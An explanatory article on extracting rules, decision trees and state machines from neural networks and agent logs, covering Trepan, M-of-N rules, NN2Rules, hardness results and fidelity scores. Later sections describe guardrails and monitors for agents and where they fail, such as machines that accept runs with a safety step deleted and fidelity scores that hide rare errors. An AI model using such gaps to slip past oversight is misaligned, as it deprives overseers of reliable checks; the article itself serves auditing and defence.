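# Rule extraction from neural networks and the distillation of agents into auditable constraints

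## What does it mean to turn an agent into rules?

Rule extraction produces, from a trained neural network, a set of rules, a decision tree or some other description that a person can read and that behaves much as the network does. Researchers took it up in the late 1980s because networks often predict better than simpler models, but nobody can tell by looking at a network why it gives a particular output. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as producing a description that is comprehensible and closely approximates the network's predictions. When the network controls an agent, a system that acts as well as classifies, the work is also called distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one.

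### Networks, policies, rules and trees

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and a constant of its own, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs for a set of examples come close to the right answers. Reading the weights afterwards explains very little about how the network produces its outputs. Craven attributes this to the number of weights (hundreds or thousands in a typical network of 1996, billions in a language model today) and to the way information is spread across the units between input and output. A property that a person would recognise often corresponds to a pattern across many of these units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

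A policy is the mapping, usually learned, from the situation an agent is in to the action it takes. In the simplest case, the situation is a list of measurements and the policy is a network that picks one of two actions. Agents built on large language models have a similar policy, which *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes as a function that takes the user's instruction and the agent's current state and returns the next action. Each action produces an observation, which updates the state, and the cycle repeats. A trace is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and tool results.

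An if-then rule joins a condition to a conclusion, as in "if the supplier is unknown, then refuse the invoice." The condition consists of yes-or-no properties called predicates. A decision tree arranges tests of such properties in order. Each internal node holds a test, each branch a possible answer and each leaf a decision, so anyone can classify a case by starting at the top and following the answers down. Every path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule.

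An expert system is a program that reasons with if-then rules obtained from human specialists. The rules are stored in a rule base, and a separate, general-purpose inference engine applies them to the facts of a case. In the classic version, someone interviews a specialist and enters the answers by hand, and the program itself learns nothing.

### An agent that approves invoices

Suppose a company runs an agent that approves or refuses invoices. Its policy is a network with five yes-or-no inputs and one output unit, trained on past decisions by the accounts staff. The weights below come from a teaching example of Craven's, but the invoice labels are invented.

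| Input | Weight if true |
|---|---|
| The supplier is on the approved list | +6 |
| The invoice matches a purchase order | +4 |
| The amount is under $1,000 | +4 |
| The invoice arrived by e-mail | 0 |
| The supplier's bank details changed in the past 30 days | −4 |

The agent adds the weights of whatever is true, subtracts a constant of 9, and approves if the result is above zero. Five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 different invoices, so an exact description in rules must exist. Three rules are enough:

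1. If the supplier is on the approved list, the invoice matches a purchase order and the amount is under $1,000, approve.
2. If the supplier is on the approved list, the invoice matches a purchase order and the bank details have not changed, approve.
3. If the supplier is on the approved list, the amount is under $1,000 and the bank details have not changed, approve.

The agent refuses everything else. The second rule holds because 6 plus 4 minus 9 is 1, and the two inputs it leaves out can only raise that total or leave it unchanged. Without the condition on bank details, the total could fall to −3, so the shorter rule would misdescribe the agent.

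The three rules cover 8 of the 32 possible invoices. Rule 1 shows that the agent pays a small invoice from a known supplier even when the bank details have just changed (6 + 4 + 4 − 4 − 9 = 1), which is easy to miss in the table. Invoices like this are typical of a common fraud in which someone takes over a supplier's e-mail account, sends a plausible invoice and asks for payment to a new account.

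An exact list of rules for a network of realistic size would usually be far too long to read, so the extracted rules become an approximation. Craven extracted a decision tree from a network that other researchers had trained to run elevators in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether a car should stop or continue. The tree had four internal nodes and chose the same action as the network in 89 to 92 percent of situations, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated the two actions about equally. That level of agreement is probably acceptable for an elevator, but for an invoice agent it would depend entirely on which invoices the rules and the agent disagreed about.

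### Replacing, explaining, constraining

Whether the three rules are correct depends on what the company wants them for.

It might switch the network off and run the rules instead. Then all that matters is whether the rules make good decisions, and rule 1 is a defect. Deleting it leaves a list that matches the agent less closely but makes better decisions. The outcome changes for only two of the 32 possible invoices, those in which the bank details have changed and everything else is in order.

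The company might instead keep the network and give the rules to an auditor who wants to know how it behaves. Deleting rule 1 would then be a serious mistake, because the auditor would get a description that leaves out the network's worst behavior.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, drew this distinction between rule extraction *using* neural networks, which aims to produce good rules, and rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to make the network understandable. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules must either copy the mistake and lose accuracy, or correct it and lose fidelity to the network. Zhou concluded that researchers should stop pursuing both at once, and should drop fidelity when they want a good rule set and accuracy when they want an explanation. That seems right in principle, though a company replacing an agent it has relied on for years would still want a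 list of the cases where the new rules behave differently.

People who deploy agents now most often want a third job done. They want the agent to keep running while a guardrail, a mechanism outside it, checks each proposed action and blocks the unsafe ones. A perfect copy of the agent is useless for this. The three rules reproduce the agent's decisions exactly, so as a guardrail they would let through every invoice it approves. A less faithful copy would block the approvals it failed to reproduce. Some of those might be bad, since, as Zhou notes, many researchers have seen extracted rules do better on new cases than the network behind them, but the company would be relying on luck. It needs a safety constraint, a condition that an action must meet or else be blocked, such as "no payment to changed bank details until someone has telephoned the supplier". That condition depends on a fact the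 network doesn't receive as input, and it has no bearing on most invoices.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set two requirements for a constraint of this kind, which they call a shield. It must ensure safety and interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour. Without the second requirement, a guardrail that refused every invoice would pass. A safety specification, in the paper's sense, rules out some bad event, and every violation has a definite point in the trace after which nothing the agent does can repair it. Their examples are a water tank that must never hold less than one litre and a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

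The shield also has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the shield has to exclude every state from which the car can no longer avoid the fall. Finding those states requires at least a rough model of how the world responds. Many guardrail rules check one action at a time, so they miss some harms that arise from several actions together. For example, ten $900 invoices may each be acceptable but together split up a $9,000 bill that should have gone to a manager.

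A constraint can block harmless actions or allow harmful ones, and the two failures have different consequences. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule for an agent that runs code: block a destructive file operation unless the file is temporary. The exception allows harmless clean-ups, but it makes the rule depend on how accurately the test identifies temporary files.

Even a one-line rule can fail to match the requirement it was written to enforce. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is a guide to the language that Amazon's cloud customers use to write rules for their agents' tools. In one of its examples, refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the rule printed beneath permits only amounts below 500, so it does not permit a refund of exactly $500. This error is on the cautious side, but another could permit something the requirement forbids.

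### Four criteria for extracted rules

The usual criteria for judging extracted rules predate this third job. They come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), and Zhou describes how each is commonly measured.

- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the extracted rules give the same output as the network.
- Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the rules give the correct output, whatever the network's output is.
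- Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs classify the test cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can understand the rules, which researchers approximate by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

The invoice rules have perfect fidelity and are easy to read. Measuring their accuracy requires someone to decide which invoices should have been paid, and measuring their consistency requires retraining the network. None of these four measures distinguishes invoices wrongly approved from those wrongly refused, which is the first thing to check in a guardrail.

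### From expert systems to guardrails

Hand-written rules came first. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that gave advice on treating infections, and its developers cared about explanation from the start. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain itself. Expert systems spread through industry in the 1980s. A well-known one, XCON, configured computer orders for the manufacturer Digital Equipment.

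*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes getting rules from a human expert and debugging them as the hardest and most expensive part of building an expert system. It proposes training a network on examples and using that as the knowledge base. Gallant tested this on an imaginary lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses. The trained network scored about 810 points out of 1,000, against 513 for always naming the most frequent answer. It could also diagnose a hydrogen fault when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other readings fitted, which a hand-written rule about hydrogen gauges would miss. The program justified its conclusions with if-then rules even though its knowledge base contained none, which Gallant found "amusing". A fuller account followed in 1988, and Zhou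 dates the field from the extraction routine in it.

Dozens of algorithms followed in the 1990s. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced one of the most general, Trepan, which queries a network on chosen cases and grows a decision tree from the outputs. Trepan produced the elevator tree. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that research was busy in the 1990s, declined afterwards and has recently revived. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers, which limits their use now.

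From 2018, researchers returned to policies, distilling agents that played games or controlled machines into decision trees, partly to prove properties of their behavior. Shields, which block an agent's risky actions, were developed during the same period and are still in use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state of a model and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

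Rules for language-model agents, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, have a different origin. In the system of Wang and colleagues, people write the rules, or a language model drafts them for people to review. One such rule pauses a bank transfer to anyone who is not a verified family member and asks the user to confirm it. Ma and colleagues start from rules written by experts and revise them automatically, using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Both systems take their standard of safety from human judgement rather than from the agent's own policy, which makes them closer to MYCIN than to Trepan.

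Distillation would offer a shortcut because expert time and human labels are scarce, while a working agent can produce as many examples of its own behaviour as needed. It remains to be settled whether rules obtained this way can safely be used to decide which of the agent's actions to block.

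## How are rules extracted from a neural network?

The invoice agent has one unit and five inputs, so a person can work out its rules by hand. Larger networks need an algorithm. Decompositional methods derive rules for each unit from its weights and then combine them. Pedagogical methods run the network on many cases and fit rules or a decision tree to the outputs, without using the weights. Both terms come from the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues.

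### Searching a unit's weights

In the simplest kind of network, a unit switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, such as the 9 in the invoice agent. A rule for the unit is a set of input conditions that guarantees that the sum exceeds the threshold, whatever the other inputs are. Subset search looks for these sets by trying each input alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. It keeps the sets that work and discards any that only add conditions to a shorter set that also works.

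A unit might have inputs A, B, C and D, with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and a threshold of 5. The two largest weights add up to only 4.1, but any three add up to at least 5.9. The search therefore returns four rules, one for each group of three inputs: A, B and C; A, B and D; A, C and D; and B, C and D.

The number of sets to try grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A rule can require an input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so *n* yes-or-no inputs give 3ⁿ possible conjunctions (conditions joined by "and"). With 20 inputs, that is about 3.5 billion. Craven explains that, within a single unit, the sign of each weight rules out one of the three options, because an input with a positive weight can never help switch the unit on by being false. That leaves 2ⁿ conjunctions, or about a million for 20 inputs, and the number still doubles with each added input.

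Early researchers therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first extraction methods in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that they still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Such a cap also excludes any rule that needs more than four conditions.

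In a network with several layers, the search runs once for each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) and each output unit. The rules then chain together. If A and B switch on a hidden unit, and that hidden unit switches on the output, then A and B imply the output. This assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often take values in between, and often have no clear meaning on their own.

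Some methods search for rules that link inputs directly to outputs, without describing the hidden units. The difficulty is checking that the network follows a candidate rule. Saito and Nakano tried only a couple of input settings for each rule, so they could accept one that the network does not follow. Gallant's later test is safer. It fixes the inputs named in the rule, lets the others take any value, and computes the range of values each unit could have, layer by layer. If the whole output range agrees with the rule's conclusion, the rule must be valid. However, the test also rejects some valid rules, because it treats the hidden units as independent when they all depend on the same inputs.

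### M-of-N rules

Together, the four rules above mean that the unit is on if at least three of its four inputs are true. This is an M-of-N rule, which can be much shorter than the equivalent conjunctions. Expressing "at least 5 of 10" as conjunctions takes 252 of them, one for each way of choosing five conditions from ten, and "at least 10 of 20" takes 184,756.

Towell and Shavlik built an extraction method around such rules. It has six steps, which run as follows on the same unit.

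1. Group the inputs with similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. The weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 form one group.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, 2.0 in this case.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. This unit has only one group, so it stays.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, since the averaging may have changed when units switch on. Assume that the threshold remains 5.
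5. Write the unit as a rule: it is on if 2.0 times the number of true inputs exceeds 5.
6. Simplify. Two true inputs give 4 and three give 6, so the rule becomes "at least 3 of A, B, C and D".

The third step saves the most work. Suppose a unit has three inputs with weight 6.1, four with weight 1.1, and a threshold of 11. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two strong inputs alone add up to 12.2. The weak inputs never change the result, so the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

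The method also uses a weaker test to remove groups. It sets each group's contribution to zero, runs the training examples through the network, and removes the group if no result changes. An input that matters only in situations missing from the training data therefore disappears from the rules. For example, if an invoice agent was trained on a year when no bank details changed, its rules could omit the input for such changes.

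When a unit keeps several groups, the last step may produce several rules. One of Towell and Shavlik's examples is a unit that switches on when 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three rules describe when it switches on: two inputs from the first group are true, or one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If the simplification would take more than five rules, the method leaves the weighted sum as it is.

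Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, and the other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of segments that cells cut out when making proteins. They translated rules from the biological literature into a network before training it on examples, so the weights started out in neat groups and the hidden units already had names. Ordinary networks have neither advantage, though Craven and Shavlik later devised a form of training that pushes weights into groups.

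The promoter network had about 3,000 connections. Subset search turned it into 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in all, while the M-of-N method produced nine rules from a network trained on the full set of examples. Towell and Shavlik call these nine "somewhat murky", and several still contain weighted sums. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99 percent of the time for promoters and 93 percent for splice junctions, compared with 87 and 86 percent for subset search. But on examples that the network got wrong, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 10 percent of the time for promoters and 31 percent for splice junctions.

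On new examples, the promoter rules were about as accurate as the network, and the splice-junction rules were slightly more accurate. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the removal of weak connections, which had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

M-of-N rules suit some problems better than others. A protein binds to a promoter when enough of several possible bonds form, which is close to an M-of-N condition. Towell and Shavlik suspect that this is partly why their method outperforms those that can produce only plain conjunctions.

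### Trepan: growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's method, Trepan, needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any network and on most other models that sort cases into classes. Craven treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network supplies the right answers, as many as the algorithm needs.

Trepan first runs the network on its training examples and replaces the true answers with the network's. It then grows a decision tree from the top down. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data because every test divides the examples between branches, so the lowest tests may rest on a handful of cases. Trepan generates extra cases to make up the shortage. In Craven's main experiments, it had at least 10,000 cases at a node before choosing a test or a decision there.

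Trepan invents a case by drawing a value for each input at random, with the same frequencies as in the training data, while ensuring that the case satisfies all the tests on the way to the node. It draws the inputs independently, so it can combine values that never occur together, such as an unknown supplier with a ten-year payment history. Trepan partly corrects for this by using the frequencies among the training examples that reach the node, if these differ enough from the frequencies higher up in the tree.

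Next, to choose a test, Trepan first looks for the single condition with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. It then tries to extend that condition into an M-of-N test by adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. At each step, it keeps the two best candidates and rejects any change that makes no statistically significant difference to how the cases divide.

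The order of growth matters because Craven wants a small tree. Trepan always expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. A node that receives 40 percent of cases and agrees on 90 percent of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10 percent and agrees on half scores 0.05, so Trepan expands it first.

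Trepan stops growing a branch when it has tested enough cases at the node and the network gives the same answer to all of them. The number required is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and z depends on the confidence required. At 99 percent confidence z is 2.33, so with a tolerance of 5 percent Trepan needs 103 cases without an exception. The user can also cap the size of the tree. Craven set the cap at 31 internal nodes and, from the trees produced during growth, kept the one that best matched the network on examples held out for this comparison.

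The table gives his results on six problems, averaged over several divisions of the data into training and test sets. C4.5 is a standard program that learns a tree from the training data without using a network. The last column gives the total number of conditions in the tree's tests.

| Problem | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Internal nodes | Conditions |
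|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 29.7 |

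Trepan and C4.5 both built decision trees from the same examples, but Trepan's were more accurate on all six problems, so going through a network helped. Craven had picked problems on which networks do better than trees, so the same gain shouldn't be expected on every problem. Trepan's trees are also more complex than their node counts suggest. A promoter tree has about 12 internal nodes but more than 100 conditions, or roughly nine per test, and it would take an experiment to find out whether people can follow tests like that.

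Craven also removed parts of Trepan to see which it needed. When Trepan drew its invented cases evenly from all possible inputs instead of imitating the training data, fidelity on ordinary test cases fell considerably in three of the six problems. This version wasted nodes on inputs that hardly ever occur. Trepan's focus on common cases suits an explanation of typical behaviour but is much less suitable for a guardrail, because the formula gives low priority to a situation that arises once in 10,000 cases, however badly the network handles it.

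Some networks are hard to approximate with a small tree. Craven applied Trepan to a network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. The tree's first test brought fidelity to nearly 80 percent, and further nodes barely improved it. The network's predictions clustered around zero, so tiny changes in the inputs flipped its answer between "up" and "down", and a small tree could not reproduce every flip. The tree was still almost as accurate as the network (60.6 against 61.6 percent), and simulated trading on its predictions earned similar profits. Later methods for policies, including VIPER, also train trees on a network's answers to queries.

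### Exact conversion

Modern networks mostly use units with more than two possible outputs, such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Methods that assume on-off units don't fit these networks. But as long as no ReLU's weighted sum crosses zero, the output of the whole network is a weighted sum of the inputs. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses this property to convert a small network into a list of rules that gives the same answer as the network on every possible input.

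Their teaching example is a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). The first hidden unit takes 4 for red or 1 for yellow, adds 1 for small or 2 for medium or big, subtracts 5, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. It therefore outputs 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other. The second hidden unit has different weights but gives the same outputs. The last unit adds the two outputs together, subtracts 1, and predicts "ripe" if the result is positive. Two rules describe the network completely: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, and a tomato is ripe if it is red and big.

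For larger networks, NN2Rules goes through the layers in order. For each unit in the first layer, it lists the combinations of input values that determine whether the unit is active, along with the weighted sum for each combination. In the next layer, it merges these lists, calculates the new weighted sums and splits any combination that doesn't yet determine whether a unit is active. At the output, it collects the combinations that lead to a positive answer. The inputs must be categories, so the user first has to sort any numbers, such as ages or incomes, into ranges.

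Lal and Mithal tried this on four public data sets, using networks with only nine hidden units. The full lists matched the networks on every case, as the method guarantees. Because these lists were long, Lal and Mithal also made shorter versions with only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
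|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The Adult Income network, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, has fewer than 300 weights and constants. Describing it exactly takes 12,802 rules, more than 40 times as many. The list is this long partly because the algorithm always considers the inputs in a fixed order, which splits some general rules into several narrow ones. Nobody will read a list that long, but a computer can search one for, say, every rule that approves a payment to changed bank details.

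The last column of the table suggests that shortening the lists is unsafe, at least for an audit, although Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely do so to make the lists easier to understand. Removing 19 of the 182 Cars rules left a list that matched the network on only about half of the network's mistakes. The missing rules probably cover inputs absent from the training data, where the network's answers were guesses. The Cars percentages are rough, because they would fit a test set with as few as 13 mistakes, but Nursery shows the same pattern.

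### What the hardness results rule out

Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, proved that finding the shortest set of conjunctions equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

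A related proof in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) helps explain why. It starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether some way of making P, Q, R and other variables true or false satisfies every clause in a long list, where a typical clause is "P or Q or not R". Wurm builds a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold. The rule "the output is always below 1" is then valid exactly when the clauses have no solution, so anyone who could quickly check rules against networks could also quickly solve the clause problem.

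The same network illustrates Golea's result. If the clauses have no solution, no input makes the network output 1, so the shortest list of rules for that output is empty. Finding the shortest list therefore shows whether a solution exists.

Wurm's theorem states that deciding whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule and can be confirmed quickly, but establishing that none exists may require an impractically long search. The theorem covers M-of-N rules as well as simple ones. Trepan and similar methods produce rules that nobody has checked on every input, and the theorem implies that a full check may be impractical for a large network.

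Both results describe the worst case. They don't rule out fast methods for particular kinds of network, and NN2Rules does convert small ones completely. They also don't rule out approximate rules, or exact lists that are longer than necessary. Even unlimited computing power cannot produce a short list where none exists. Expressing "at least 10 of 20" takes 184,756 conjunctions, and only a richer kind of rule can make it short.

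### State machines from networks with memory

Unlike the networks discussed so far, which process each case independently, a recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its hidden values back into itself at each step, so earlier items affect later outputs. Rules for such a network have to describe what it retains, and they usually take the form of a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each new item either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one.

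*Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes an early experiment in which a network learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s unless they contained a forbidden substring. If the forbidden substring is 000, a machine with four states can perform this task. Three of the states record whether the string so far ends in no zeros, one zero or two zeros, and the fourth records that 000 has already occurred. The question is whether the trained network, whose hidden values can vary continuously, contains anything like these four states.

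Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and their colleagues looked for the states by grouping similar hidden values. They divided each hidden unit's range into equal intervals, which cut the space of hidden values into boxes. Starting from the network's initial values, they fed in each possible symbol, noted which box the network landed in, and continued from there until no new boxes appeared. Each box became a state and each move between boxes became a transition. They then used a standard procedure to merge states wherever doing so didn't change the machine's output. If the machine's output differed from the network's on the training strings, they tried a finer grid.

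John Kolen criticized this approach in his 1993 paper *Fool's Gold*, arguing that the extracted machine may reflect how the observer divides up the hidden values more than what the network does. Two hidden values in the same box count as one state, but after a few more symbols they may drift apart and produce different outputs.

For example, an invented network checks whether brackets balance using one hidden value, which starts at 0.9, halves with every opening bracket and doubles with every closing one. The brackets balance if the value ends at 0.9. If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into four equal intervals, 0.9 and 0.45 fall in separate intervals and all the smaller values fall in the lowest one, so the extracted machine has three states. Eight intervals give four states, and sixteen give five. The network itself has no fixed number of states, so these numbers come from the choice of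 intervals.

The three-state machine also makes mistakes. After three opening brackets and two closing ones, the network's value is 0.45, which correctly indicates that one bracket is still open. The machine can't distinguish two open brackets from three, so it has already returned to its starting state and classifies the string as balanced. The error would never appear on training strings with at most two brackets open at a time.

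In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav proposed a method that relies much less on the initial grouping. It adapts L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The first is whether a given string is acceptable. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct, and the teacher must give a counterexample if it is not. Running the network answers only the first kind, so Weiss and colleagues look for counterexamples in another way.

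The method compares the machine proposed by the L* algorithm with a second, rough machine built by grouping the network's hidden values. Whenever the two disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it to see which is wrong. If the proposed machine was wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to build a better one. If the rough machine was wrong, the method splits the group responsible and resumes the comparison. The search ends when the two machines agree or time runs out.

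The grouping now only suggests where to look, and every correction to the machine comes from something the network did. That answers much of Kolen's objection. It doesn't prove that the final machine is right, since the two machines could agree and both be wrong about the network. No finite machine is right for the bracket network, and a longer search only produces larger ones. The counterexamples can be more useful than the machine. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple e-mail addresses until it made no errors on its training or test data, but their search still quickly found short strings that it misclassified.

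### State machines from agents' logs

Researchers often cannot see a language-model agent's hidden values or feasibly run it on millions of invented inputs, but they do have logs of its runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from these logs alone, using successful and failed runs together.

The method first reduces each message in a trace to a short label, usually the name of the tool that the agent called. A coding agent's run might become "user, search, edit, search, execute". The method then arranges all the runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch, and merges all points reached by the same label. Both "search" steps in the example become one state, with arrows to "edit" and "execute". Finally, the method deletes any transition that occurs only once across all runs, unless it is the only way out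 of its state. The result always has one state per label, plus a start state.

A state in this machine therefore records only the agent's latest action. Suppose an invoice agent either phones the supplier, opens the invoice and pays it, or receives an e-mail, opens the invoice and refuses it. Merging the two "open invoice" steps gives a machine that also allows the agent to receive an e-mail, open the invoice and pay. The machine has lost the rule that a phone call must come before payment, which the agent followed in both cases. The labels also lose information, since payments of $5 and $50,000 get the same label if the agent uses the same tool for both.

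Cho and colleagues deliberately let the machine accept sequences that are not in the log, because a machine that allowed only the exact logged runs would reject almost every new one. They tested the method on twelve public data sets covering tasks such as repairing software, browsing the web and serving customers. The machines had between 7 and 43 states and took at most about a tenth of a second to build. Cho and colleagues measured how well the machines describe new runs using replay fitness, the share of a run's steps for which the machine has a matching transition. It was at least 0.997 on every data set.

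A machine that accepted every run would score 1, so Cho and colleagues also tested the machines on false runs. On the eight data sets of real runs with known outcomes, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of real runs with the steps shuffled. Subtler changes got through more often. When a single step was deleted from a run, the machines rejected between 61 and 98 percent of the altered runs, depending on the data set. An auditor would want to catch such a deletion if the missing step was a safety check.

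On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues built one such machine from the runs of four different language models, and it replayed each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the sequence of actions depends more on the tools, tasks and instructions around a model than on the model itself. If so, the machine describes rather little of any one model's policy, since two models could take the same path through it and differ completely in which refunds they grant.

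Replay fitness did about as well as random guessing at telling failed runs from successful ones, because agents that fail mostly do so through permitted steps. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one, was about 0.5. Cho and colleagues got much better results by training a separate classifier on statistics from the machine, such as how often a run visits each state and how improbable its transitions are. The classifier's AUROC reached 0.94 on the telephone-company tasks in tau2-bench and 0.89 on ATBench, a collection of runs labeled safe or unsafe.

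They also tried a simple monitor that stops a run when the agent keeps looping. On runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, it flagged a run 32 percent of the way through on average. Of the flagged runs, 86 percent failed, and the monitor caught 95.5 percent of all failures. But 84 percent of all runs in the data set fail, so flagging every run gives a slightly higher F1, the harmonic mean of these two measures (0.914 against 0.904). Ranking the runs by features from the state machine at about the same point gave an AUROC of 0.66, which is better than chance but far too low for deciding on its own which runs to stop.

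## What does a fidelity score show, and what can it hide?

Fidelity is the usual evidence that extracted rules describe the network they came from. Zhou defines fidelity and accuracy by comparing three outputs for each test case x: the correct output h(x), the network's output N(x) and the rules' output R(x).

fidelity = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ N(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(R(x) ≠ h(x))

P is the share of test cases on which the two outputs differ. The first formula doesn't use the correct output, so measuring fidelity requires no labeled data. A company can compare its invoice agent with the extracted rules on a million old invoices without deciding which invoices it should have paid.

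The formulas quantify Zhou's dilemma, because every case the network gets wrong lowers the rules' fidelity, their accuracy, or both. Suppose a network handles 90 of 100 invoices correctly. Rules that always agree with the network also get 90 right, while rules that get all 100 right agree with the network on 90.

In Zhou's terms, a safety audit is extraction *for* a network, so fidelity is the score that matters. But an overall fidelity score is weak evidence for an audit, because the auditor cares most about the agent's mistakes, which are usually a small share of the test cases. For example, Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules matched their network almost perfectly on the training examples, but rarely when the network was wrong.

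If the company wants to use the rules to block actions, it needs to know how often the rules are right about unsafe actions. Fidelity is only indirect evidence of that.

### From fidelity to accuracy

Fidelity does limit how often the rules can be wrong. If the network is right about a case and the rules agree with it, the rules are right too. So whenever the rules are wrong, either the network is also wrong or the rules disagree with it, which gives

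P(R ≠ h) ≤ P(N ≠ h) + P(R ≠ N).

The rules' error rate is at most the network's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If the network is wrong in 4 percent of cases and the rules disagree with it in 1 percent, the rules are wrong in at most 5 percent. They are also wrong in at least 3 percent, because the network's error rate is likewise at most the rules' error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

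In Craven's experiment on votes in Congress, the network's error rate was 7.8 percent and Trepan's tree disagreed with the network in 3.2 percent of cases, so the tree's error rate could have been as high as 11 percent, but it was 8.7 percent. The task was to identify which of two parties a politician belonged to, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, one of them was right. The figures therefore imply that the tree was wrong in about 2 percent of cases where the network was right, and corrected the network in about 1 percent.

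An extracted model can have a high fidelity score and still lack whatever made the network worth copying. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to its outputs. The network accounted for 87 percent of the variation in costs, and a linear formula trained directly on the data accounted for 78 percent. The formula fitted to the network reproduced 92 percent of the variation in the network's outputs but accounted for only 67 percent of the variation in costs. Training a readable formula directly on the data therefore worked better here than copying the network, the opposite of what Craven found with trees.

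### Rare cases and long runs

The bound counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 10,000 invoices include 20 frauds, and the agent refuses those 20 and approves the rest. The single rule "approve every invoice" agrees with the agent 9,980 times, so its fidelity is 99.8 percent, yet it misses every fraud the agent catches. A small test set can raise the score further. A random sample of 300 such invoices has a 55 percent chance of containing no fraud, in which case the rule scores 100 percent.

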